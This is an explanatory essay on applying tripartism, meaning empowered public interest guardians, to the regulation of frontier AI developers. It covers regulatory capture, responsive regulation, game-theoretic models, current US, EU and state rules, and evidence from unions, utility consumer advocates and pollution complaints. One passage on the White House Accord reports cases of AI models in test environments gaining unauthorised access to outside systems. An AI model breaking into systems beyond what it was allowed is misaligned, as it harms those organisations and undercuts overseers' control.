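# Tripartism and empowered third parties in the oversight of frontier AI developers

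## Frontier AI developers, their regulators and the risk of capture

Tripartism is a proposal from regulatory theory to give public interest groups a formal role alongside the regulator and the regulated firm, so that those two cannot quietly settle matters at the public's expense. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set it out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, partly out of concern about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. That concern now extends to the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose regulators are new, short of staff and still working out what they may ask for.

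### Developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier models are a subset of foundation models, which take very large amounts of data and computing power to train and can serve many purposes, from writing software to analysing scientific results. Few companies can afford to train frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed eight examples as of March 2025, each from a different company: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

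The leading American developers each publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Typically, the company picks a dangerous capability, such as helping a person with little training to make a biological weapon, and describes a threshold at which a model would count as having it. It then tests new models against the threshold and promises certain safeguards (tighter security, stronger refusals, a delayed release) for any model that crosses it. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Some laws now require developers to publish them, but the developers still write the thresholds, run most of the tests and are the first to judge the results.

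### Responsive regulation

Responsive regulation is the theory that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate to sanctions only when firms do not cooperate. A company fined for every lapse is likely to call its lawyers and stop volunteering information, but companies will soon ignore advice from a regulator that never fines anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the theory as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base because most cases should end there. Warnings come next, then penalties, and finally the loss of the firm's licence to operate. On his website, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of the lower steps until they fail.

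The steps of the pyramid depend on one another. Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* explains that Ayres brought game theory to Braithwaite's field research, which led to the conclusion that gentle persuasion works only if the regulator can credibly escalate. The regulator should also forgive the firm and de-escalate once it complies. The appropriate step depends on the firm. A company that wants to comply needs only advice, one that calculates whether compliance pays needs a credible threat, and one that cannot comply should leave the market.

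Under Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, for example, the regulator can respond to a shop that misleads customers about prices by first giving advice and a warning. If these fail, it can use compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices before turning to criminal prosecution. Customers can also sue for damages. Scott contrasts this with a "broken pyramid", in which the regulator has nothing between a warning and a draconian measure such as revoking a licence. Firms discount the threat because they know the regulator will hardly ever carry it out. He also describes British watchdogs, including the prisons inspectorate, that had no formal sanctions and took their findings to the press as their strongest measure.

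Critics make the serious objection that this approach lets officials treat similar breaches differently based on private judgements about a firm's attitude, and that outsiders may never learn the reasons. Scott responds that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and record. That helps, but in individual cases outsiders may still be unable to tell whether a regulator is lenient with a company because leniency is working or because the company has won it over.

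### What counts as capture

People use "capture" loosely, often for any decision that an industry likes. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it more strictly, as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own interests. They argue that anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, and show that the industry worked for the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

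Capture differs from corruption. An official who takes a bribe breaks the law for private gain, and may do so only once and without changing policy. Capture can happen without any crime, when an industry moves policy through lawful lobbying, officials' hopes of a later job, or years of friendly meetings.

A regulator that agrees with a company because the company is right has not been captured. Almost any rule benefits somebody in the industry, so the existence of winners does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892 advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that such a commission would increasingly share the railroads' views as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what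 one interested party expected to happen.

Dependence on industry for information is harder to classify. If a regulator's only evidence about a model comes from the company that trained it, the regulator's decisions may favor the company even if no one tried to influence them. This is not yet capture under the definition above, which requires intent. It becomes capture when the company deliberately exploits the dependence, for example by choosing which test results to share. The regulator would struggle to detect this change.

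Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new agency, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it. They think weak capture is common and strong capture is much rarer than economists have supposed. The distinction matters for tripartism because adding a public interest group to an agency makes sense only if the agency is worth keeping.

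### The rules in December 2026

California passed the first American law aimed specifically at frontier models, as Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) noted. The law, SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days. Each new frontier model needs a public transparency report summarising the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but need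 not make these reports public. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law, for up to $1 million per violation.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

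The European Union's AI Act regulates developers more closely but requires them to publish less. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The results go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the Act does not require them to be published. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

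The United States has no federal statute on frontier safety. In June 2026 the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected federal AI legislation listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent (Steptoe, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The most discussed draft, the Great American AI Act, would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged it the best federal framework proposed so far, but worse than nothing as drafted because of its effect on the states. In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*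 (Smith, 2026) still described American AI law as a patchwork, though the Democrats' coming control of both chambers of Congress could bring a federal standard.

The European regime has the middle of the enforcement pyramid and something close to its tip, since withdrawal from the market resembles the loss of a licence. California's regime stops at fines, which are small for the firms concerned. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and a $1 million penalty is less than a millionth of that. Such a company probably worries more about bad publicity, or a court case that makes internal documents public, than about the fine.

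### The White House Accord

In place of a statute, the federal government has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Five of the executives came from frontier developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips on which the other companies train their models.

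The companies undertook to set up four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop models from breaking into outside computer systems.
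2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and sees that the company deals with the problems.

The clause about breaking into systems followed recent disclosures by three of the signatories, which Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The disclosures included four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models, running in test environments, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

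The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The third layer brings in an outside auditor, but the company engages the auditor, who reports to the company's own board. None of the four layers gives a regulator or a public interest group a role. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

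### Why capture is a live worry

None of this proves capture. The Accord's terms plainly suit the industry, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry had pushed policy there. That case is harder to make because, according to webindia123, the summit followed suggestions from technology executives that frontier development should slow down or risk a loss of control. At least some of the firms were asking for more restraint than the government wanted to impose. The concern is mostly that capture could happen as real regulators take shape, and it rests on the structure of the industry.

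Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator deals with the same people for years and needs each company's goodwill to learn much about its work. Scott cites the sociologist Donald Black's finding that enforcement tends to soften as regulators and the people they regulate come to share a social world. Governments have tried to counter this by rotating inspectors or appointing people who have never worked in the industry. Both remedies require qualified outsiders, and frontier AI has few. Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Where no settled test exists, a regulator has to rely on the judgement of people with long experience of these models, many of whom gained it at the companies.

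People also move between AI developers and the government bodies that oversee them. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic the following year. Neither move suggests any impropriety, and a rule against such hiring would have kept some of the best people available out of the institute. But Carpenter and Moss describe a commissioner at the US telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes in several industry-friendly decisions and, little more than a year later, became a vice-president at a company the agency regulated. They treat such a case only as grounds for suspicion. Someone must be able to examine the decisions themselves to establish whether the suspicion is justified.

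In AI that is often impossible. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" across the industry in key areas, including safety practices and testing before release. The government has added to this opacity. In the summer of 2026 the White House drew up a framework for vetting frontier models before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, found that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would know the details. There can be good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a published list of what testers look for in a cyber weapon would help the people building one. But if officials approve a model they should have stopped, only they and the companies they were vetting will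 know what standard they applied.

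## What tripartism is and why it should deter capture

Rotating inspectors and hiring outsiders make it harder for a company to win over its regulator, but also make it harder for the two to work together. The argument for tripartism starts from that problem.

### Why cooperation and capture go together

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) develops an argument the two first made in *Tripartism* (1991). The argument starts from an earlier study of 96 Australian regulators by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Those agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from the industry. The industry may have captured the agencies, or inspectors and firms may have cooperated because they expected to meet again. The findings fit both explanations because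 the same conditions encourage both capture and cooperation. Frontier AI, with its few developers and small pool of experts, meets most of these conditions.

Repeated dealings also encourage corruption. A bribe is worth more to both sides if they can repeat it, and over time each can learn at little risk whether the other will keep quiet. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that anyone looking for corrupt police should start with the squads that deal for years with the same gambling or drug operators, rather than the detectives who investigate burglaries.

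The usual remedies for capture break up the relationship between officials and firms. Under rotation, an inspector may never see a firm again. An agency that covers many industries meets each company less often. Strict rules leave officials with few favours to sell, but they also stop officials from accepting a cheaper way to cut pollution than the one in the rulebook. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the long relationships and wide discretion, but with a third party present when officials use them.

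### Information, a seat and the power to prosecute

Tripartism gives a public interest group, the guardian, all the information that the regulator has, and extends that access to the group's members. It gives the guardian a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm make a deal. It also lets the guardian sue or prosecute under the regulatory statute on the same terms as the regulator. (In labour relations the word has an older meaning, a bargain over economic policy between government, employers and unions.)

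In the simplest case, workplace safety, an elected union representative walks round the factory with the government inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, and receives the report and any later letters. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representative can take the enforcement action instead. Ayres and Braithwaite note that most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws roughly along these lines.

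None of the three powers is much use alone. A guardian without the regulator's information cannot tell a sensible compromise from a sell-out, and the regulator and the firm can ignore a guardian who cannot take them to court. Ayres and Braithwaite still expected guardians to negotiate far more than they sued, since a lawsuit is expensive and comes after the deal. They blamed part of the paralysis of American regulation on groups that feared capture and sued for tighter rules, which removed the flexibility that good deals need.

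Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the guardian of a particular law to be the group best able to "contest" the public interest behind it, and they thought this group would often have private interests of its own. An environmental group is an obvious choice for pollution law, but car rental companies might be good guardians of a law on car quality, and flour millers might be the first to notice a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. In the simplest version, the state or a council of such groups picks one guardian for each field. That guardian helps to enforce existing rules; writing new rules would require more participants. Scott thinks their book's influence came mostly from what it said about the state, and that scholars and officials took much longer to absorb what it said about everyone else.

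### The enforcement game

To show why a third player should help, Ayres and Braithwaite took over a model by the political scientist John Scholz. A firm emits sulphur. It can comply with the aim of the regulations or evade them. The agency can cooperate, which means overlooking technical breaches and letting the firm meet the aim in its own way, or it can deter, which means close monitoring and insistence on every rule. Scholz gave each combination a yearly result:

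| | Agency cooperates | Agency deters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by deterring. So in a single round the firm evades and the agency deters, which removes 75 tons and costs the firm $3 million, although both sides would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

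If the game is repeated, the two sides can sustain cooperation by playing tit for tat. Each cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move, so cheating in one round brings retaliation in the next. This deters cheating only if the players give enough weight to future rounds. Let T be a player's payoff from exploiting a cooperative opponent, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when neither does, and S the payoff from being exploited. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round, which reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. *Tripartism* gives the political scientist Robert Axelrod's conditions for cooperation to last: δ must be greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

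On Scholz's figures, both fractions, the firm's and the agency's, are one half. As a rough guide, if rotation makes an inspector and a plant manager think they probably won't deal with each other again, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate.

### How capture changes the payoffs

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the agency cares about. They measure it with a number, α, between 0 and 1, which rises with the firm's spending on lobbying. They count both friendly meetings and bribes as lobbying. The agency's new payoff is α times the firm's payoff plus (1 − α) times its own old one. An α of 0 leaves the agency's aims unchanged, and an α of 1 makes them the same as the firm's.

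Because the agency now counts some of the firm's loss as its own, it finds cracking down on a compliant firm less attractive. It also loses less when the firm cheats, because it counts some of the firm's gain as its own.

Whether capture does harm depends on whether the firm and the agency were already cooperating and on how capture changes their behavior. In what Ayres and Braithwaite call inefficient capture, the two sides were cooperating, but the agency grows so friendly that it no longer retaliates. The firm starts to evade, and society is worse off. In "zero-sum" capture, they were already fighting, and the agency gives up. The firm gains and the public loses, usually by more than the firm gains, and cheats get an advantage over their honest competitors. In what they call efficient capture, the two sides were also fighting, but a friendlier agency stops harassing a firm that was willing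 to comply. They begin to cooperate, and both gain.

Capture can be desirable when the agency's original aims took no account of what its demands cost the firm, since the firm is part of society too. *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), a review of the book, likewise argues that capture can force an agency to consider costs it had disregarded. Carpenter and Moss later proposed a stricter definition, under which this would not count as capture because it does not turn policy away from the public interest. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the observation is useful because a guardian who treats every concession to a company as a betrayal will block good deals as well as bad ones.

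The same friendliness produces both good and bad capture. With the two sides' payoffs on a common scale, the agency stops squeezing a compliant firm once its friendliness, α, exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), and starts to tolerate cheating once α exceeds (P − S)/(T − S). Scholz's evenly spaced figures make both thresholds one third, so an agency friendly enough to stop squeezing a compliant firm will also tolerate cheating, and the firm, given the choice, will cheat. Friendliness can produce the good kind without the bad only if the agency loses more by tolerating cheating than it would gain by squeezing a compliant firm.

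Ayres and Braithwaite hoped to widen that range through a professional culture in which officials would disapprove as strongly of a colleague who harasses a cooperative company as of one who ignores a dishonest company. Such a culture may well be achievable, but nothing in the game produces it.

### What a guardian adds

Tripartism adds public interest groups that share the uncaptured agency's goals and can prosecute on their own. A firm that wants to evade the rules must then win over the agency and every group, because a single prosecution would defeat the evasion. If there are N groups, each as expensive to win over as the agency, capture costs N + 1 times as much, while the gain from evasion stays the same. Some people also cannot be bought, and one such person can make everything the firm has spent on the others useless. Ayres and Braithwaite mention Ralph Nader, the American consumer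 campaigner, whom no sensible company would try to bribe.

Whether capture is worthwhile for the firm depends heavily on the cost of winning over the guardian. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evasion is worth 10 to the firm and winning over the agency costs 4.

| Who stands in the way | Total cost of capture | Firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 4 | 6 |
| Agency and a guardian who costs 7 | 11 | −1 |
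| Agency and a guardian who costs 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Agency and two guardians who cost 4 each | 12 | −2 |
| Agency and a guardian who costs 1 | 5 | 5 |

A guardian makes capture unprofitable only if winning it over costs more than 6, the profit the firm has left after winning over the agency. One guardian as resistant as the agency is not enough, but two are. The cheap guardian in the last row barely reduces the firm's profit and may do harm, since its presence reassures everyone else that somebody is watching. The price could be a bribe, but it could also be a grant, access to senior people or the prospect of a job.

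Even a guardian that nobody can buy may fail to notice evasion. Suppose that a firm it catches loses only the 10 it gained by evading. The firm has still spent 4 on the agency, so evasion is profitable on average only if the guardian catches it less than 60% of the time. If the firm must also pay a penalty of 5, that threshold falls to 40%. The less evasion a guardian catches, the larger the penalties must be to deter firms.

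An overzealous guardian causes a different kind of damage. For example, the firm and the agency might find an unorthodox way to meet the law's aim that saves the firm 3 compared with following the rulebook and leaves the public better off by 2. If the guardian prosecutes the technical breaches anyway and the defence costs the firm 4, the firm ends up 1 worse off than if it had followed the rulebook. Next time it will follow the rulebook, and the public will lose its gain of 2. A guardian that sues good and bad firms alike also gives firms less reason to behave well.

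Ayres and Braithwaite call the zealous group their major concern. They give several reasons to expect one, including that union leaders can win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a quiet settlement, and that an environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. But they argue that exclusion causes much of the zeal. *Tripartism* quotes the political scientist Joel Rogers on excluded groups: "people stand on their rights because they have nothing else to stand on." A group that cannot see whether a firm is complying cannot reward compliance, so its best policy is to attack every time. A group that rarely gets a chance to have influence will take all it can from each one.

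This argument is persuasive for groups that want results and have had no means of getting them. It is less persuasive for a group whose donors pay for conflict, because joining the negotiations does not change who funds it. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that members who learn what cooperation has achieved will vote the zealots out, and that a zealot who goes to court must persuade a judge against the evidence of both the firm and the agency. The judge is probably the more dependable safeguard, though a firm that wins in court may still have had to pay for its defence.

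### The argument from empowerment

The game assumes that the firm and the agency have equal power and that each calculates its own interest. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that real firms often break rules through ignorance or incompetence, and that officials may be lenient because they find conflict unpleasant. So they added a second argument from the republican tradition in political theory, which values citizens' active participation in government and the civic habits that participation teaches.

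It starts from unequal power. The people who benefit from a regulation are usually many and scattered, while those who pay for it are few and organised. Voters may get a strict law passed, but the companies are the ones who turn up, year after year, while officials decide what it means in practice. Suppose the law calls for a safety level of 100, the agency asks for 100 and the firm offers 80. They settle at 90. Now a guardian joins them and asks for 120, and a settlement halfway between the two outside demands lands on 100, as the law intended. The guardian would have to ask for more than 140 before the result was further from the law than the 90 they would have reached without it. (The numbers are again only an illustration; the general rule, that the guardian must overshoot by more than twice as much as the firm undershoots, is theirs.)

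This works only if the law deserves enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they idealise in assuming it does, since statutes often contain favours to special interests. If a law is bad, a guardian would only make its enforcement more effective.

They also claim that power creates trust rather than suspicion. An employer has little reason to build a relationship with one worker among hundreds, but if that worker is the elected safety representative and can stop production, a prudent employer will want to be on good terms with them. The regulator can also penalize a firm and stay on friendly terms with it by pointing out that the guardian would have prosecuted otherwise. And an official can no longer avoid conflict by going easy on companies, because leniency now starts a dispute with the guardian.

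A guardian who lives with the results of regulation may also know things that the regulator does not. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a nursing home that promises its inspector to stop serving cold food. The inspector won't return for a year, but the residents eat there every day and can easily tell whether the home has kept its promise. This advantage would carry over only partly to AI, because the public can see how a released model behaves but not what happened in the tests before its release.

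The two arguments do not fit together perfectly. The first relies on changing the incentives of calculating people, while the second relies on participation changing what people want. Ayres and Braithwaite call the first "crude materialist" and the second "naive idealist", and say that each is weak alone. They claim that incentives protect the idealists from cheats, and that shared norms cover the many cases nobody has the resources to police. In the game, an official who takes a bribe to treat an honest firm reasonably has improved matters, but republicans can still condemn the bribe because they care about how officials reach their decisions as well as the results.

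### Who guards the guardian?

The guardians who watch regulators need watching too, because firms can win over either. Appointing someone to watch the guardian creates the same problem again, and the sociologist Susan Shapiro had already described how such layers multiply without end. Ayres and Braithwaite tried to avoid this with contestable guardianship, in which rivals can challenge and replace the guardian.

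They borrowed the idea from the economics of contestable markets. A company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if another could easily enter and take its customers. In the same way, a guardian might stay honest for fear of being replaced. The threat comes from other groups that want the seat and from people inside the guardian's own organisation who want its leader's job. Even when a regulator has no guardian, the possibility that a group could step in can discipline it. In the early 1980s one of them headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees writing product standards. It declined many other invitations "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes, so the standards body knew that the consumer groups could still turn up.

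In the numerical example, contestability deters capture even when the guardian is cheap to buy. If a guardian costs 1 to win over and an equally cheap challenger appears each time one is bought, the firm breaks even after buying six and loses on the seventh. Under perfect contestability, new challengers never stop appearing, so the firm cannot buy them all however much it spends.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that few real markets are truly contestable, and they cite studies of American airlines, one of them by Ayres, that failed to find the effects the theory predicts. They thought politics might do better if information about deals reached the members of many groups, and if the state gave the third-party role only to internally democratic groups and moved it when a group lost popular support. They did not expect most members to pay attention, and pictured long periods of apathy with an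 occasional alarm and, now and then, a purge.

Openness to rivals is the hardest condition to meet in frontier AI. A challenger can accuse a guardian of selling out only if it knows what the guardian agreed to, and some of that information is dangerous to share when it concerns tests for biological or cyber weapons. The fewer people who are allowed to see the evidence, the more the arrangement resembles ordinary guardianship, in which everyone else has to trust the guardian.

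### Objections and replies

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a sharp early criticism published in 1993, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite did not take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better.

The game assumes that a firm must buy influence from each group separately and that every group shares the public's interests. Neither assumption is safe. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they had less legal competition. The Baptists were sincere and nobody had paid them, yet they gave politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers wanted. A sincere group could serve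 a firm's competitors in much the same way. Groups that share a funder, a political party or a circle of friends may also all give way together, in which case adding more of them does not make the system correspondingly harder to capture.

Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated some of this criticism. They discuss guardians who serve "fourth interests", such as an activist who wants a seat in parliament, and they allow that capture may come without lobbying, from a general belief that what suits business suits the country. Their remedy is to tell a group's members what its leaders have achieved, which is weak given how little attention the two expect members to pay. A better reply is that the criticism applies to every arrangement. Interest groups already influence regulators, and the firms among them already have access. The criticism shows that giving a rival group formal access too can fail,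 but it does not show that excluding rivals is better. It is still a reason to choose several guardians with different sources of money and different enemies, rather than rely on one.

Another worry is that a third party will stop the company and the regulator from speaking frankly. A company may admit a fault to an inspector that it would never admit in front of a campaigner with the power to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this and would allow private meetings between any two parties, as long as any agreement is brought back to all three. But much of the capture could happen in those meetings, and the third party would see only the resulting agreement.

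Weak third parties may be a bigger problem than zealous or corrupt ones. In the workplaces that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, worker representatives were more often apathetic or deferential than combative. Legal rights do little for people who cannot afford a lawyer or a technical adviser, and Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has "no power base and no information base". They wanted the state to pay for both. For countries where the state lacks capacity, Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (2005) suggests two substitutes: networks of non-governmental organisations that share the work of regulation, and fees for private parties who prosecute successfully. Fees would attract guardians motivated by money, which helps only where the profitable cases are also the important ones.

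Ayres and Braithwaite called their case purely theoretical and not ready to put into practice. They doubted that consumer representatives would ever match industry's experts on a technical committee, and thought the realistic aim was for them to become "credible watchdogs". A representative who can follow the discussion and raise an alarm outside the committee may make the experts more careful, even if she loses most of the votes.

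## Evidence from other industries and whether it carries over

Ayres and Braithwaite offered tripartism as a theory. Most of the evidence came later, from industries that gave outsiders some, but rarely all, of a guardian's powers.

An outsider can improve compliance by finding breaches the regulator would have missed, by pressing the regulator to act on breaches it already knows about, or by pressing the firm directly. These effects are often hard to tell apart in official records. A good watchdog may double the number of recorded violations even while firms break the law less often, because it exposes a larger share of their violations.

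### Unions and workplace safety

American workers can request inspections from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and accompany the inspectors, though they cannot prosecute. Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, compared union and non-union manufacturing plants using records from 1985. Union plants were more likely to be inspected and to have a worker representative present, and inspectors cited more violations there and imposed larger penalties. But dangerous plants may attract both unions and inspectors, so the unions may not have caused these differences.

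Sojourner and Yang's *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* avoids that problem by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote to represent the staff with those where it narrowly lost. It draws on 31,052 workplaces that voted between 1985 and 2009. A union win led to about 7 extra inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, against an average of 30. All of the increase came from inspections prompted by complaints rather than those OSHA schedules itself. Inspectors also cited about 2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces. The extra complaints do not seem to have been frivolous, since an inspection was just as likely to find violations where the union had won.

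Workers had the same legal right to join inspections before the vote, but rarely used it. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that rights do little for people without an organisation to support them. The study's main weakness is a suspicious jump in the number of vote results at the 50% line, which suggests that employers or unions sometimes swayed the closest votes. However, the two groups of workplaces looked alike beforehand, and leaving out the closest votes gave similar findings.

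More enforcement did not clearly make workers safer. Sojourner and Yang found no significant effect on injuries, though their records missed more than half of workplace deaths. Li, Rohlin and Singleton's *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (2022) used a similar design with better accident data and found no detectable effect on the average accident rate. Rates did fall in the part of the distribution already below 2 cases per 100 workers, mostly in manufacturing and where the union represented many workers. An earlier draft, *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (2017), covered only manufacturing and concluded that union elections improved safety, so the result seems to depend on the workplaces studied. Unions that barely win a vote are also often weak, and only about half of all winning unions sign a first contract.

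Simple comparisons can give the opposite result. Manzo, Jekot and Bruno (2021), in *The Impact of Unions on Construction Worksite Health and Safety*, found that union construction sites were 19% less likely to have a violation in 2019. Union sites may be safer, but union workers may also call inspectors in over smaller hazards, so that a larger share of the union sites inspected have no violations.

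Coal mines provide the strongest evidence that unions save lives. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) studied 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, adjusting for size, age, location and past safety record. Union mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29–83% fewer deaths, but reported over 25% more injuries of other kinds. Morantz suspects this increase reflects a difference in reporting, because deaths are hard to hide, while a non-union miner with a repetitive-strain injury may fear reprisals for mentioning it. Researchers writing in The American Prospect (2023) likewise found that unions make employers more likely to send OSHA legally required injury data.

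Morantz could not rely on comparing the same mine before and after a change in union status, because too few mines gained or lost a union. More experienced or better-paid crews could therefore explain part of the gap. The comparison probably also understates the benefit to some degree, because most scholars think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise. Earlier studies, using data from the 1970s and 1980s, found no benefit. If the effect is real, it may come partly from a power that few other unions have. The union's contract with mine operators allowed its safety committees to shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases, without waiting for a regulator.

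### Consumer advocates in electricity regulation

The American consumer advocate is the closest thing to a guardian in these studies. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up a publicly funded office to represent customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The office sees everything the company files, calls its own witnesses and can appeal the regulator's decision in court.

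In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) examined all 1,349 major price reviews between 1980 and 2007. In states with a consumer advocate, regulators allowed companies a return on shareholders' capital that was 0.45 percentage points lower, which cut the average company's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Companies in those states also asked for fewer reviews, either because they controlled their costs better or because they put off requests they expected to lose.

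Advocates work mainly by giving the regulator evidence it has to answer. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois company, asked for a return of 11%. The state's advocate hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The regulator allowed 10.045%, below even the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. The regulator was free to reject the expert's figure, but a court could have overturned a decision that ignored the evidence. The average advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million in 2009, so a guardian doesn't need to match an industry's resources to influence its regulator.

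The study measures prices rather than compliance or safety, and a lower return helps customers only until the company starts to neglect its network. States chose whether to create an advocate, often after fuel costs had risen steeply, and the study's statistical correction for this may be incomplete. Advocates also shifted prices in favour of households over businesses, although most have a duty to represent every kind of customer.

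### Citizens, nonprofits and polluters

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from an experiment in China. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 24,620 large polluting plants to groups. Between May and December 2020, when a plant in one group broke its emissions limits, volunteers complained on the social media site Weibo and tagged the local regulator. For a second group, they complained privately to the regulator or the plant. They made no complaints about a third group. Public complaints cut violations by about 62% relative to the third group, and private complaints cut them by about 24%. Public complaints also lowered the sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions by 12.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from plants that had broken the limits shortly before the experiment.

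Meters at every plant already sent hourly readings to the regulator and the public, so the complaints revealed nothing new about emissions and detection cannot explain these results. Pressure on the regulator explains much of the effect. When the researchers paid for about ten extra likes and shares on half of the public complaints, the chance of an on-site investigation rose by nearly 65%. They found no clear difference between the effects of private complaints to regulators and to plants, which suggests that direct pressure on firms works too. Regulators did not seem to neglect other plants as a result of the complaints.

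The setting probably made success easier. Most large plants already owned the equipment they needed to comply, and broke the limits by switching it off to save energy. Local officials also knew that a protest could end their careers, and a regulator with less to fear from public anger might not do as much.

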